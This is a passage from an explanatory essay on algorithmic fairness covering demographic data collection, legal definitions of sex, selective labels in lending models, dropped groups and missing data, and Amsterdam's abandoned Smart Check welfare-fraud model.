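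Self-identification also produces errors, and they matter most for small groups. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked people whether the gender they identified with was the same as their sex registered at birth. About 262,000 people, or 0.5% of those aged 16 and over, said it wasn't. Critics noticed surprisingly high rates in places where many people spoke English as a second language, and in 2024 the figures lost their status as accredited official statistics. If a group makes up 0.5% of the population and 0.5% of everyone else misunderstands the question and ticks the group's box, about half of the people recorded in the group don't belong to it.

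### Whether to collect the data

A bank that doesn't know its customers' race can't find out whether it approves Black and white applicants at different rates. It may still treat them differently, because addresses and spending patterns are related to race. The experiments on race-blind algorithms discussed earlier provide another reason to collect data on race.

American mortgage lenders have to ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex. If someone applying in person declines to answer, the lender has to record a judgement based on appearance or surname, so a single column of data can mix self-identified and perceived race. For most other consumer loans, the rules generally forbid lenders from asking, though there are exceptions, such as when a lender tests its own compliance. Researchers and journalists have used the mortgage data to expose racial gaps in approvals, which is much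 harder to do for car loans.

McKane Andrus and Sarah Villeneuve describe the risks of collecting demographic data in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022). Individuals can lose privacy, be put in the wrong category, or have their data used for purposes they didn't expect. For groups, collection can extend surveillance of communities that institutions already watch closely, and official categories can misrepresent what belonging to a group means. A group may also lose the power to define unfair treatment for itself if everyone comes to accept the institution's metric.

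Labels that help auditors find errors affecting a minority can also help a government find its members. During the Second World War, the US Census Bureau gave the army information about where Japanese Americans lived, which helped it to intern them. Scheuerman and colleagues describe facial software in China that was trained to recognise and track people who look Uyghur. They also cite a recent case in which contractors working for Google targeted homeless people of colour to get more varied face images, as an example of adding diversity without considering the ethics of collecting it.

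Andrus and Villeneuve want institutions to face these questions before and during the collection of such data, though they don't conclude that nobody should collect it. They doubt that good methods and enough data alone can overcome discrimination. The nonprofit Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* adds that work on bias may draw attention away from other, possibly more serious harms. For example, a system that tracks workers' toilet breaks could treat all workers equally and still harm them.

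Collecting data to test for bias seems easier to justify than attaching it permanently to every customer's file. With a standard statistical test, a bank needs only about 300 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 30% and 20%. It could ask a random sample, keep the answers away from the staff who make lending decisions, and delete them afterwards. People who distrust the bank might refuse to answer, which could distort the result. An organisation they trust might get more replies and could also help decide what to ask. Small groups would need a larger sample, or the analysis may miss them.

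### The European rule

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, bans the use of data about race, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other "special categories" unless an exception applies, such as a person's explicit consent. Sex and age aren't on that list, but a company still needs a good reason to collect them. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a French railway company that made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought a ticket online. The court held that the company didn't need to know this to sell a ticket or write politely to its customers.

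The AI Act of 2024 created an exception for finding and correcting bias. It applied to companies that provide high-risk AI systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit and public benefits. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, extends the exception to organisations that use these systems and to other AI systems and models. The European Commission had proposed that the processing need only be "necessary", but the Parliament and the Council kept the stricter standard of "strictly necessary". The conditions include the following:

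- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation protects the data, disguises people's identities and limits who has access.
- It doesn't pass the data to anyone else.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
- It records why it needed the data.

This answers several of Andrus and Villeneuve's worries about privacy and reuse, but it gives the people in the data no say over the categories. It lets institutions check for bias without giving the people they make decisions about a right to demand a check. The Act's separate duty to examine the data behind high-risk systems for bias won't apply until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. And because an organisation can't pass on data it holds under the exception, an outside auditor may have to rely on the organisation's own results, while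 researchers like Obermeyer and colleagues needed the records themselves.

### Official definitions of sex

A company can choose its own categories for many purposes, but the law defines some of them. In April 2025, in a case brought by the campaign group For Women Scotland, the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 refer to biological sex. A trans woman is therefore not a woman under the Act, even if she has a gender recognition certificate. The Act still protects her from discrimination based on gender reassignment, and from discrimination by someone who believes she is a biological woman.

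The court reasoned that the Act would be incoherent if a certificate changed a person's sex, since its rules on pregnancy, for example, make sense only if "woman" is a biological term. Public bodies also have a duty to reduce the disadvantages faced by protected groups. The court said they would struggle to identify those disadvantages if one group contained women with different biology and experiences and another contained some trans people without certificates. A month earlier, a government-commissioned review by the sociologist Alice Sullivan had recommended that public bodies record biological sex by default and ask about gender identity separately. It argued that mixing the two makes statistics on health, crime and pay less reliable.

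Trans people and organisations that support them object that a record of birth sex can reveal that someone is trans to any official who opens the file, and British law makes it an offence in many circumstances for officials to disclose that a person has a gender recognition certificate. They also argue that a trans woman whom others see as a woman may face the same sexism as other women, which a column for biological sex would record as happening to a man. An employer that records only biological sex couldn't detect this pattern, but one that also asks about gender identity could, if enough trans people felt safe answering for their answers to be analysed.

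The ruling doesn't stop British organisations from asking both questions. American federal policy is more restrictive. An executive order President Trump signed in January 2025 defines sex as "an individual's immutable biological classification as either male or female". It tells federal agencies to use that definition, to offer only those two options on forms that ask for sex, and not to ask for gender identity. The order argues that recognising gender identity in place of sex harms women by opening their shelters and other single-sex spaces to men, and that government policy should rest on biological fact.

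Agencies then removed questions about gender identity from several surveys, including the National Crime Victimization Survey, which researchers had used to estimate how often transgender people are victims of violence. Opponents say that removing the questions hides discrimination instead of ending it, and that two fixed categories misdescribe some people born with intersex conditions. Passport holders sued over a related policy that requires passports to show sex at birth, arguing that a document that doesn't match a person's appearance exposes that person to harassment. In November 2025 the US Supreme Court let the government enforce the policy while the case continued, saying that sex at birth, like country of birth, is a historical fact.

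The order governs federal agencies, so a private bank can still ask its customers about gender identity. But researchers often need federal surveys as a benchmark, for instance to check whether a bank's sample includes about the right share of trans people. British and American officials both give accuracy as a reason for recording biological sex, and they have a strong case for some purposes, such as screening for cervical or prostate cancer. But a border guard or a facial recognition camera reacts to a person's appearance, and an auditor checking whether either treats trans people fairly needs to know who is trans.

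## Who is left out of the system

A bank's audit covers only the people in its records, even if it has recorded their race and gender perfectly. People it refused in the past may be missing from the repayment data, and analysts delete others because they belong to a very small group or left a box blank. If an automated system cannot score someone, it may pass them to staff or turn them away. Some people would rather be left out, such as a benefit claimant who wants a person to hear their case, or a pedestrian who gains nothing from being in a police database. Whether exclusion harms someone depends mostly on who chose it, whether the person knows about it, and what they get instead.

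### What a bank learns from its own loans

Because of selective labels, a model trained on a bank's repayment records estimates

$$P(Y=1\mid X=x,\ D=1),$$

the chance of repayment among *approved* applicants with features $x$. The bank needs $P(Y=1\mid X=x)$, the chance among all applicants with those features, and the two can differ.

Suppose 100 people apply with the same income and credit history, and 60 of them would repay. A loan officer interviews everyone and lends to 50, of whom 40 repay. A model trained on these loans learns a repayment rate of 80%. If the bank then replaces the interviews with the model, the model will treat all 100 applicants as 80% likely to repay, when the true figure is 60%.

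The two probabilities are equal if past decisions depended only on features in the data, but this helps only with the kinds of applicants the bank sometimes approved. If the bank refused everyone with a credit score below 650, it has no repayment data on them, and the model has to extrapolate from people with better scores.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, simulated a new bank. They drew 10,000 credit scores from a population of 80% white and 20% Black applicants, based on real score data. The bank breaks even if 70% of its borrowers repay. It first lends to everyone above some starting score, then trains a model on the results and lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%.

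With a starting score of 650 or more, the model's decisions were essentially useless to the bank, no matter how much data it collected. Lower starting scores could produce nearly optimal decisions, with a smaller racial gap in approvals than the most profitable policy. But the useless models approved both groups at equal rates, so an auditor who checked only for equal approval rates would have preferred them.

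Waiting for more data may not help. Some learning algorithms change a model only when it makes mistakes on its training data. If a bank's first cut-off is too strict and its model makes no mistakes about the loans it granted, the algorithm leaves the model unchanged, and the bank keeps refusing the people it used to refuse. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that such a bank never reaches the best policy.

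Their remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of approval. In one version, the chance rises smoothly with the score, so the bank will occasionally refuse people it expects to repay. Another version approves everyone the bank expects to repay and gives the rest a chance that shrinks as their predicted risk grows. The bank then weights each loan by one divided by the borrower's chance of approval. A borrower who had a 10% chance counts as ten people, the borrower and about nine similar applicants whom the bank refused.

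The researchers tested this on the COMPAS data, treating the re-arrest records as the truth and using each method to choose whom to release over 200 rounds. Fixed cut-offs did slightly better at first. After about 100 rounds, the methods that took chances had better total results, and their release rates for white and other defendants were consistently closer together. In one of two artificial datasets, however, better decisions came with a wider gap between groups. Taking chances gives an institution more accurate knowledge of the people it used to refuse, but using that knowledge won't always make the rates more equal.

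The experiment also puts people at risk. A person who gets a loan by chance could default and damage their credit record, but they did ask for the loan. If a court releases a defendant by chance and the defendant attacks someone, the victim never agreed to that risk. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that random decisions in criminal justice need a wider ethical debate. The method is much easier to defend for small loans, particularly if the lender tells applicants about it.

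### Unfairness that survives a correction

A bank might try to make up for past prejudice by adjusting its model until it passes a fairness test. Kallus and Zhou (2018) prove in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that the group the bank treated worse before can remain worse off even after this adjustment.

Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 creditworthy people, with scores spread evenly from 1 to 100. In the past, the bank lent to all of these people in A but only to those scoring above 50 in B. It now wants to satisfy equal opportunity by approving 60% of creditworthy people in each group, and it sets the cut-offs using data on its past borrowers.

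| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy people | 100 | 100 |
| Past borrowers among them | 100 | 50 |
| Cut-off that approves 60% of those borrowers | Above 40 | Above 70 |
| Share of all creditworthy people approved | 60% | 30% |

The old policy accepted only B's strongest applicants, so the correction sets a higher cutoff for B. An auditor who used the same records would find 60% in both groups. Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt", because the bank had trusted low-scoring people in A but not in B. They show that the problem can also arise when a bank is selective with both groups but stricter with one.

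Kallus and Zhou's real example is stop, question and frisk, the New York police practice of stopping and searching pedestrians. They trained a hypothetical model to choose whom to search, using records of people police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. They adjusted the model to target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in those records, then estimated how it would treat the city's population.

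| Group | Innocent people targeted, in the police records | Innocent people targeted, in the city |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

A stricter adjustment, which also equalised how often the model missed people with weapons, left a range from 15% for white people to 22% for white Hispanic people.

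The city figures are rough because police have no records of people they didn't stop. Kallus and Zhou used census data on each precinct instead. They assumed that the people stopped in a precinct resembled other residents of the same race in every other recorded respect, including the reasons for suspicion. This assumption is hard to believe, and the true gaps could be larger or smaller. A bank is in a better position because it can keep the applications of people it refused and use them to reweight its data.

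If an auditor tests a bank's current lending policy for equal opportunity using only the people it approved, the audit can't find a gap between groups. Everyone in the data has a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point this out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* and study an alternative, in which a model predicts the missing outcomes of the people the bank refused.

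That can mislead too. If the auditor wants to compare the share of each group who can repay,

$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}+(r_1e_1-r_0e_0),$$

where $r$ is a group's refusal rate and $e$ is how far the predictions overstate repayment among those refused. Say the predictions are 10 percentage points too high in both groups, and the bank refuses 60% of one group and 30% of the other. The measured gap is then wrong by 3 points, although the model is equally wrong about both groups. Valdrighi and colleagues designed an algorithm that limits this error as well as the measured gap. In partly artificial tests it did about as well as one that could see everybody's true outcome.

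### Groups too small to keep

Researchers who study fairness also remove people from their data. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 142 publications. Of these, 69 used the COMPAS data, and 59 of those gave enough information to show how they handled its six racial groups.

| Treatment of the six groups | Publications |
|---|---|
| Dropped some of them | 38 |
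| Merged some of them | 20 |
| Kept all six | 1 |

Of the 59 publications, 53 kept only two racial groups of defendants. Asian and Native American defendants appeared as separate groups only in the one publication that kept everybody, and the defendants would have had no way of knowing this. The publications dated from 2021 or earlier, but a check of work from 2023 found much the same practices.

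Simson and colleagues suspect that researchers do this partly because many methods are simpler with two groups. A better reason is that results for a handful of people are unstable. They admit there is "no easy way around this" and recommend that researchers keep small groups and report how uncertain the results are. That seems right, because readers who see a wide margin of error at least learn that nobody knows how a system treats Native Americans. The study covers research, not industry, though companies often take their methods from research.

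To see how much such choices matter, the same team looked at data on a Portuguese bank's telemarketing calls. Nine articles had prepared the data in seven ways, using different dataset versions, protected categories, and age groupings. The team trained 13 models on each of the seven preparations and ranked them. Rankings by predictive performance were similar across preparations, with an average correlation of 0.75. Rankings by fairness were almost unrelated, at 0.04, and the second-fairest model under one preparation was the second least fair under another. This is good evidence that data preparation can decide which model looks fairest, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dropping small groups.

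In a related experiment reported in *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) built 61,440 versions of a model that predicts which Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. They scored each version's fairness in 28 ways, varying whether they merged all racial minorities into one group, whether they left certain groups out of the test, and which places or kinds of people they included. The score was the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive and false positive rates, from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (the worst possible). For 94.5% of the models, changing only the scoring method moved the score by at least 0.9. A company could publish the most flattering result, which the researchers call "fairness hacking".

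Very small groups probably explain much of that movement. When the researchers kept the nine racial groups separate, the score was the largest gap between any two groups. The smallest group made up only 0.01% of the training data. If a test includes two people from a group, one wrong prediction can change the group's rate by 50 percentage points. So these models may not have treated large groups very differently, but the result shows that a company's fairness score means little unless the company also states whom it tested.

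### Incomplete records

Analysts often exclude anyone whose record is incomplete. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, cite a review in which 81% of studies across several disciplines did so.

People whose records have missing values may differ from everyone else. *Fairness without Imputation* (2021) gives an example from a survey of American high school students. Parents' answers had about 6% to 7% more missing values for students from under-represented minorities than for white and Asian students. On questions about a second caregiver, the difference was 15%, because more of the minority students lived with a single parent. A form written for two-parent families therefore makes other families' records look incomplete, and an analyst who deletes incomplete records removes those children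 from the data.

People also leave boxes blank on purpose. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Missing Values*, note that members of protected groups may withhold information they fear will be used against them. An analyst who deletes incomplete rows then removes these people from the data altogether, even if they withheld only one answer. At the time, some common fairness-testing software deleted incomplete rows or columns automatically, and other packages expected the user to have dealt with them already.

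Martínez-Plumed and colleagues compared complete and incomplete rows in three datasets. In Adult, a widely used dataset on American incomes, 7.4% of rows had missing values. Among complete rows, the share of people earning more than $50,000 was 10.4 percentage points higher for white people than for others. Among incomplete rows, it was only 3.6 points higher. The difference between groups was smaller among incomplete rows in all six comparisons, and the researchers concluded that these rows were "fairer" and worth keeping. Bhatti and colleagues warn against this kind of inference, since incomplete rows may contain more people from both groups who did badly.

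Bhatti and colleagues also provide the best evidence for deletion. They created artificial gaps in three datasets on credit, criminal justice and income, sometimes making gaps more common in the disadvantaged group. On average, deletion produced higher fairness scores than any of three simple ways of filling the gaps.

That counts against the claim that deletion always makes a model less fair. But a better score isn't enough reason to delete people from the data. At the invented clinic, the gaps narrowed after an analyst dropped patients without records. The model will also still have to process applications with boxes left blank.

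### People whom a system can't score

About 7 million American adults have no credit record, according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025), and another 25 million have a file too thin to produce a score. Together they make up about 12% of adults. Counting them is difficult. In June 2025 the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, roughly halved its estimate of how many people had no record. American Banker's *Credit invisibility is half the problem we thought it was* explains that a credit bureau had left some categories of files out of the data it supplied. Most of the people the CFPB reclassified still had no score.

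A credit score based on a thin file may also be inaccurate. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied the credit records of 50 million Americans. To get round the selective labels problem, they checked whether people refused a mortgage repaid other debts, such as car loans. The scores were 7% to 9% worse at predicting default for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others.

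Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and gave disadvantaged groups more weight, but these changes did little to reduce the difference in accuracy. Features of the credit files, such as few loans or a short history, explained about half of the difference. They estimate that equally precise scores for all groups would cut the gaps in mortgage approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would correct refusals that made no economic sense.

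This creates a vicious circle, because each refusal leaves a person with fewer loans on file the next time they apply. Lenders could break it by taking chances on some applicants, as Kilbertus and colleagues propose, or by looking at other records, such as rent payments. Those records can help a reliable tenant with no loans, but they also give lenders more information about people's private lives, so applicants should be able to choose whether to share them.

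### Referral to staff

A lender can also let its system decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to staff. It might approve everyone with a predicted repayment chance above 90%, refuse everyone below 60%, and refer the rest. People with little credit history may be referred more often, because the model has less data on them.

Whether that protects them depends on the staff. Suppose the system refers 10% of group A and 30% of group B to them, and gets 5% of the remaining cases wrong in each group.

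| Staff's error rate | Overall errors, group A | Overall errors, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.7% | 4.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 6.5% | 9.5% |

Group B does better than group A if the staff are careful and much worse if they are careless, but an auditor who examined only the automated decisions would report 5% for both groups. If referral takes three weeks, some applicants will lose the house they wanted to buy, even if the staff eventually approve them.

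In the United States, for example, the Federal Housing Administration insures mortgages for people without a credit score, but the lender's staff must assess these applicants by hand, using evidence such as rent payments. This takes more paperwork than an automated approval, but it is far better than refusing them automatically.

Direct evidence on how people fare after a referral is scarce. The closest studies are of staff who see a computer's advice before deciding, and they give little reason to assume that a human will correct bad advice. In an experiment published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI system's help. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system's recommendations as a fair one's. The doctors who reviewed patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study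 also did little to correct the algorithm's bias. Staff might do better if they judged the case before seeing the score.

Anyone who wants to know whether referral helps needs the lender's results for referred applicants, including how long they waited and how many gave up. Even those results would not show any mistaken refusals by the staff, because of selective labels.

### The right to refuse an automated decision

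Article 22 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is one example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If an institution relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

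In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the Article to a German credit agency. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score when deciding whether to lend. An agency therefore can't avoid the rule on the grounds that the lender makes the final decision.

British law is now more permissive. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organisations automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. So a British borrower usually can't insist on a human decision from the start, but can ask for one after a refusal.

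The case for the British approach is that most people want a quick answer and would consent to automation anyway. The objection is that people who have just been refused must notice the mistake themselves and find time to argue. This went badly in Australia, where, as Simson, Pfisterer and Kern recount, the "robodebt" system often overestimated how much welfare recipients had been overpaid and left them to prove the estimates wrong.

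Both laws deal with opting out of automation, and neither gives anyone a right to access it. An applicant with little credit history can't demand the instant decision that others get. A welfare office that bars some claimants from its automated service for their own good may be acting paternalistically. A claimant who asks for a caseworker, by contrast, has made their own choice, though it is worth little if the caseworker simply copies the computer's answer.

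Refusals can also affect the people who stay in the system. Suppose residents of one neighbourhood distrust a bank and often ask for a human decision. If the bank trains its model only on automated cases, it will have less data for assessing their neighbours. Adding data on the loans its staff approved would only partly fix this.

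## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model as a test of all three choices

In 2019 Amsterdam began building a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to show that it could do better than the national government, whose use of an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits became public that same year. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

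The city disclosed its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reprints the main article, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the analysis. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that this required trust, and that the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

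Before Smart Check, caseworkers screened every application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. Smart Check would take over the first screening. The city hoped to find more errors with fewer investigations, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

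According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess. That is a paternalistic reason for investigating someone. But *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, also mentions keeping welfare affordable, so the project wouldn't meet Dworkin's condition that the person's own good be the only motive.

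### What the label recorded

The city took the training label, "investigation-worthy", from 3,400 past investigations. City employees had chosen whom to investigate and then judged what they found. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had the label, although Bodaar's figures suggest that most investigations of applications find nothing wrong. Unless the training cases were unusual, an application could apparently be labelled "investigation-worthy" even if the applicant had done nothing wrong.

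Selective labels made this worse, because the city had results only for people its staff had already investigated, and its usual process flagged about 7% of the beneficiary population. The model therefore learned from a group in which the label was common but had to score a population in which it was much rarer.

The city could have asked several employees to assess a random sample of applications independently. That would have shown how often they disagreed and what ordinary applications looked like, but it would also have meant scrutinising more people without cause. Defenders of institutional control are right that the city's staff knew the label's weaknesses better than an outsider could, but the staff used it anyway.

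### Features, groups and applicants

Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The city excluded gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that can reveal ethnicity. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from the features, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went forward for investigation.

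The city still used sensitive features, including age, gender and nationality, to test the model. It didn't check whether the model treated parents differently, although a scorecard it had used earlier counted parenthood as a risk factor. Lighthouse Reports did check, and found that full-time parents were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might also treat migrant women unfairly even if its results for migrants as a whole looked fair. This stage is good evidence for letting outsiders add groups to an audit, because they thought of groups the city had missed.

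The model covered every application for living expenses. According to the Algorithm Register, when the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it needed investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model hadn't flagged.

Smart Check did not cover people who were entitled to welfare but never applied. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find them instead. Smart Check could reduce wrongful payments and needless investigations, but an audit of its results could not show how many people were going without money they were owed.

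### Which mistakes the city counted

Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. Its fairness metric, the "false positive share", was the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. Lighthouse Reports compares it with three alternatives for the city's first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
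| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with sound applications who were wrongly flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the second measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. The city rejected that measure as too narrowly concerned with efficiency. The city's own metric also has a practical advantage, since staff can calculate it by checking only the flagged applications. To calculate the last measure, they would also need to know which unflagged applications were sound.

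But the city's metric makes the gap look small. If $b$ is the share of a group labelled investigation-worthy, then

$$\text{false positive share}=(1-b)\times\text{false positive rate},$$

where the false positive rate is the last row of the table. The figures imply that $b$ was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones. Non-Dutch applicants with sound applications were therefore 70% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants with sound applications, but the city's metric put the difference at about 30%, because fewer non-Dutch applicants counted as having sound applications in the first place. If staff had labelled some of them unfairly, the metric would have counted those flags as correct.

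### The first test and the correction

The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's metric, people with non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western nationality. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which few institutions do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers had the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often, so the model hadn't simply copied their choices about whom to investigate. It could still have learned a bias in how investigators labelled their cases. That bias would be hard to detect because the city used the investigators' judgements to decide which flags were wrong.

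To correct the bias by nationality, the city reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to investigation-worthy cases involving people with Western nationality and less to those involving people with non-Western nationality, and did the reverse for cases without the label. A standard version of this method gives each case with group $a$ and label $y$ the weight

$$w(a,y)=\frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}.$$

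Suppose that each group makes up half of the data, and that 60% of non-Western cases and 40% of Western cases have the label. A labelled non-Western case then gets a weight of $0.5\times0.5/0.3$, or about 0.83, and a labelled Western case gets 1.25. After weighting, half of each group has the label. By using this method, the city's staff decided for every applicant that the model shouldn't learn the difference in labels, a judgement much like the "we're all equal" assumption that Friedler and colleagues describe.

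The correction gave Western and non-Western applicants nearly the same false positive share on the old applications, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants. The city had tried to correct only for nationality.

### The pilot

Amsterdam then used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the Algorithm Register gives April to July.

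| Test | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Gender more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, on past applications | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Reports differ on how well the pilot went otherwise. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance of finding an application worth investigating barely changed. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives. It calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is more persuasive on performance because it uses published totals, while the city's summary has no figures.

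The city has a better case on bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. That is a 22% relative difference, but a difference that large or larger would arise by chance about one time in six. If the model had wrongly flagged 25% of the men, the same relative difference would be much less likely to arise by chance. The model had also replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city couldn't compare its bias with theirs on the same applications.

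Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because the label was so common in the training data. Raising it could have reduced needless investigations, but a low threshold wouldn't explain why the bias had changed direction.

The pilot also exposed a weakness in relying on documentation. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still presents the model as fairer and more accurate than staff. A resident who read only that entry wouldn't learn how the pilot turned out.

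### What the Participation Council wanted

The Participation Council advised the city on welfare and had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. In late 2021, city staff presented Smart Check to the council and explained the data, the features and the bias analysis. Two more meetings followed. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop.

Open Research Amsterdam records three objections from the council. It thought that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory. It worried that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control. And it considered the use of personal data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city could reply that caseworkers already read every application, including the other 97%.

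The city removed age from Smart Check and cut the number of features, but continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported it, because there was "too much emotion" about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, said the group had distrusted Smart Check from the start. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the burden of paperwork and officials' suspicion of claimants.

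Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* describes the council's contribution as "valuable input". That is a fair description of its comments on the features, but the council's main advice was to abandon the project, and the city treated this as advice on how to improve the model. None of the recorded objections concerned the label, perhaps because it came from thousands of past judgements, which are harder to question than a list of features. The episode therefore supports giving affected people both real power over whether to build a system and independent technical help.

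The elected city council, a separate body from the Participation Council, had even less influence. Its members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### Why the city stopped

In early November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the project. He argued that the city hadn't shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. De Koning and others had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The city council agreed with Groot Wassink the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

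Amsterdam deserves credit for testing the model before it could harm anyone, measuring its own caseworkers' bias, giving critics the means to examine its work, and giving up a project its staff still believed in. Groot Wassink said that other parties would rightly have criticised him if he had defended a biased algorithm, which is how defenders of institutional control expect accountability to work.

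The Participation Council had asked for the same outcome 20 months earlier. A veto would have saved money and spared the pilot's applicants. It might also have left the caseworkers' bias undiscovered, since the city measured that bias while developing the model. However, the city could have measured it without developing a model.

Stopping also meant going back to those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that this meant choosing a process with its own biases. The month before Groot Wassink's decision, the city's executive had agreed in a letter to the local audit office that human bias is at least as hard to detect as an algorithm's (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by the time of the 2025 investigation.

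Civic republicans would point out that nothing had forced Groot Wassink to stop. In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. The decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly, promises a replacement, and doesn't mention Smart Check. But an advisory body can't check an institution's power very well if the institution can ignore its advice and then dissolve it.

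### Rotterdam's earlier model

Rotterdam gave welfare recipients risk scores between 2017 and 2021 and investigated those with the highest, according to *Rotterdam risk score*, an online account of the system. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that the model used age, sex and marital status, all demographic factors that Amsterdam left out or said it would avoid. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code designed to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Its audit office published a highly critical report in 2021, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI*. The journalists could examine the training data only because the city had accidentally released it. They found bias against women, parents and people who weren't native Dutch speakers.

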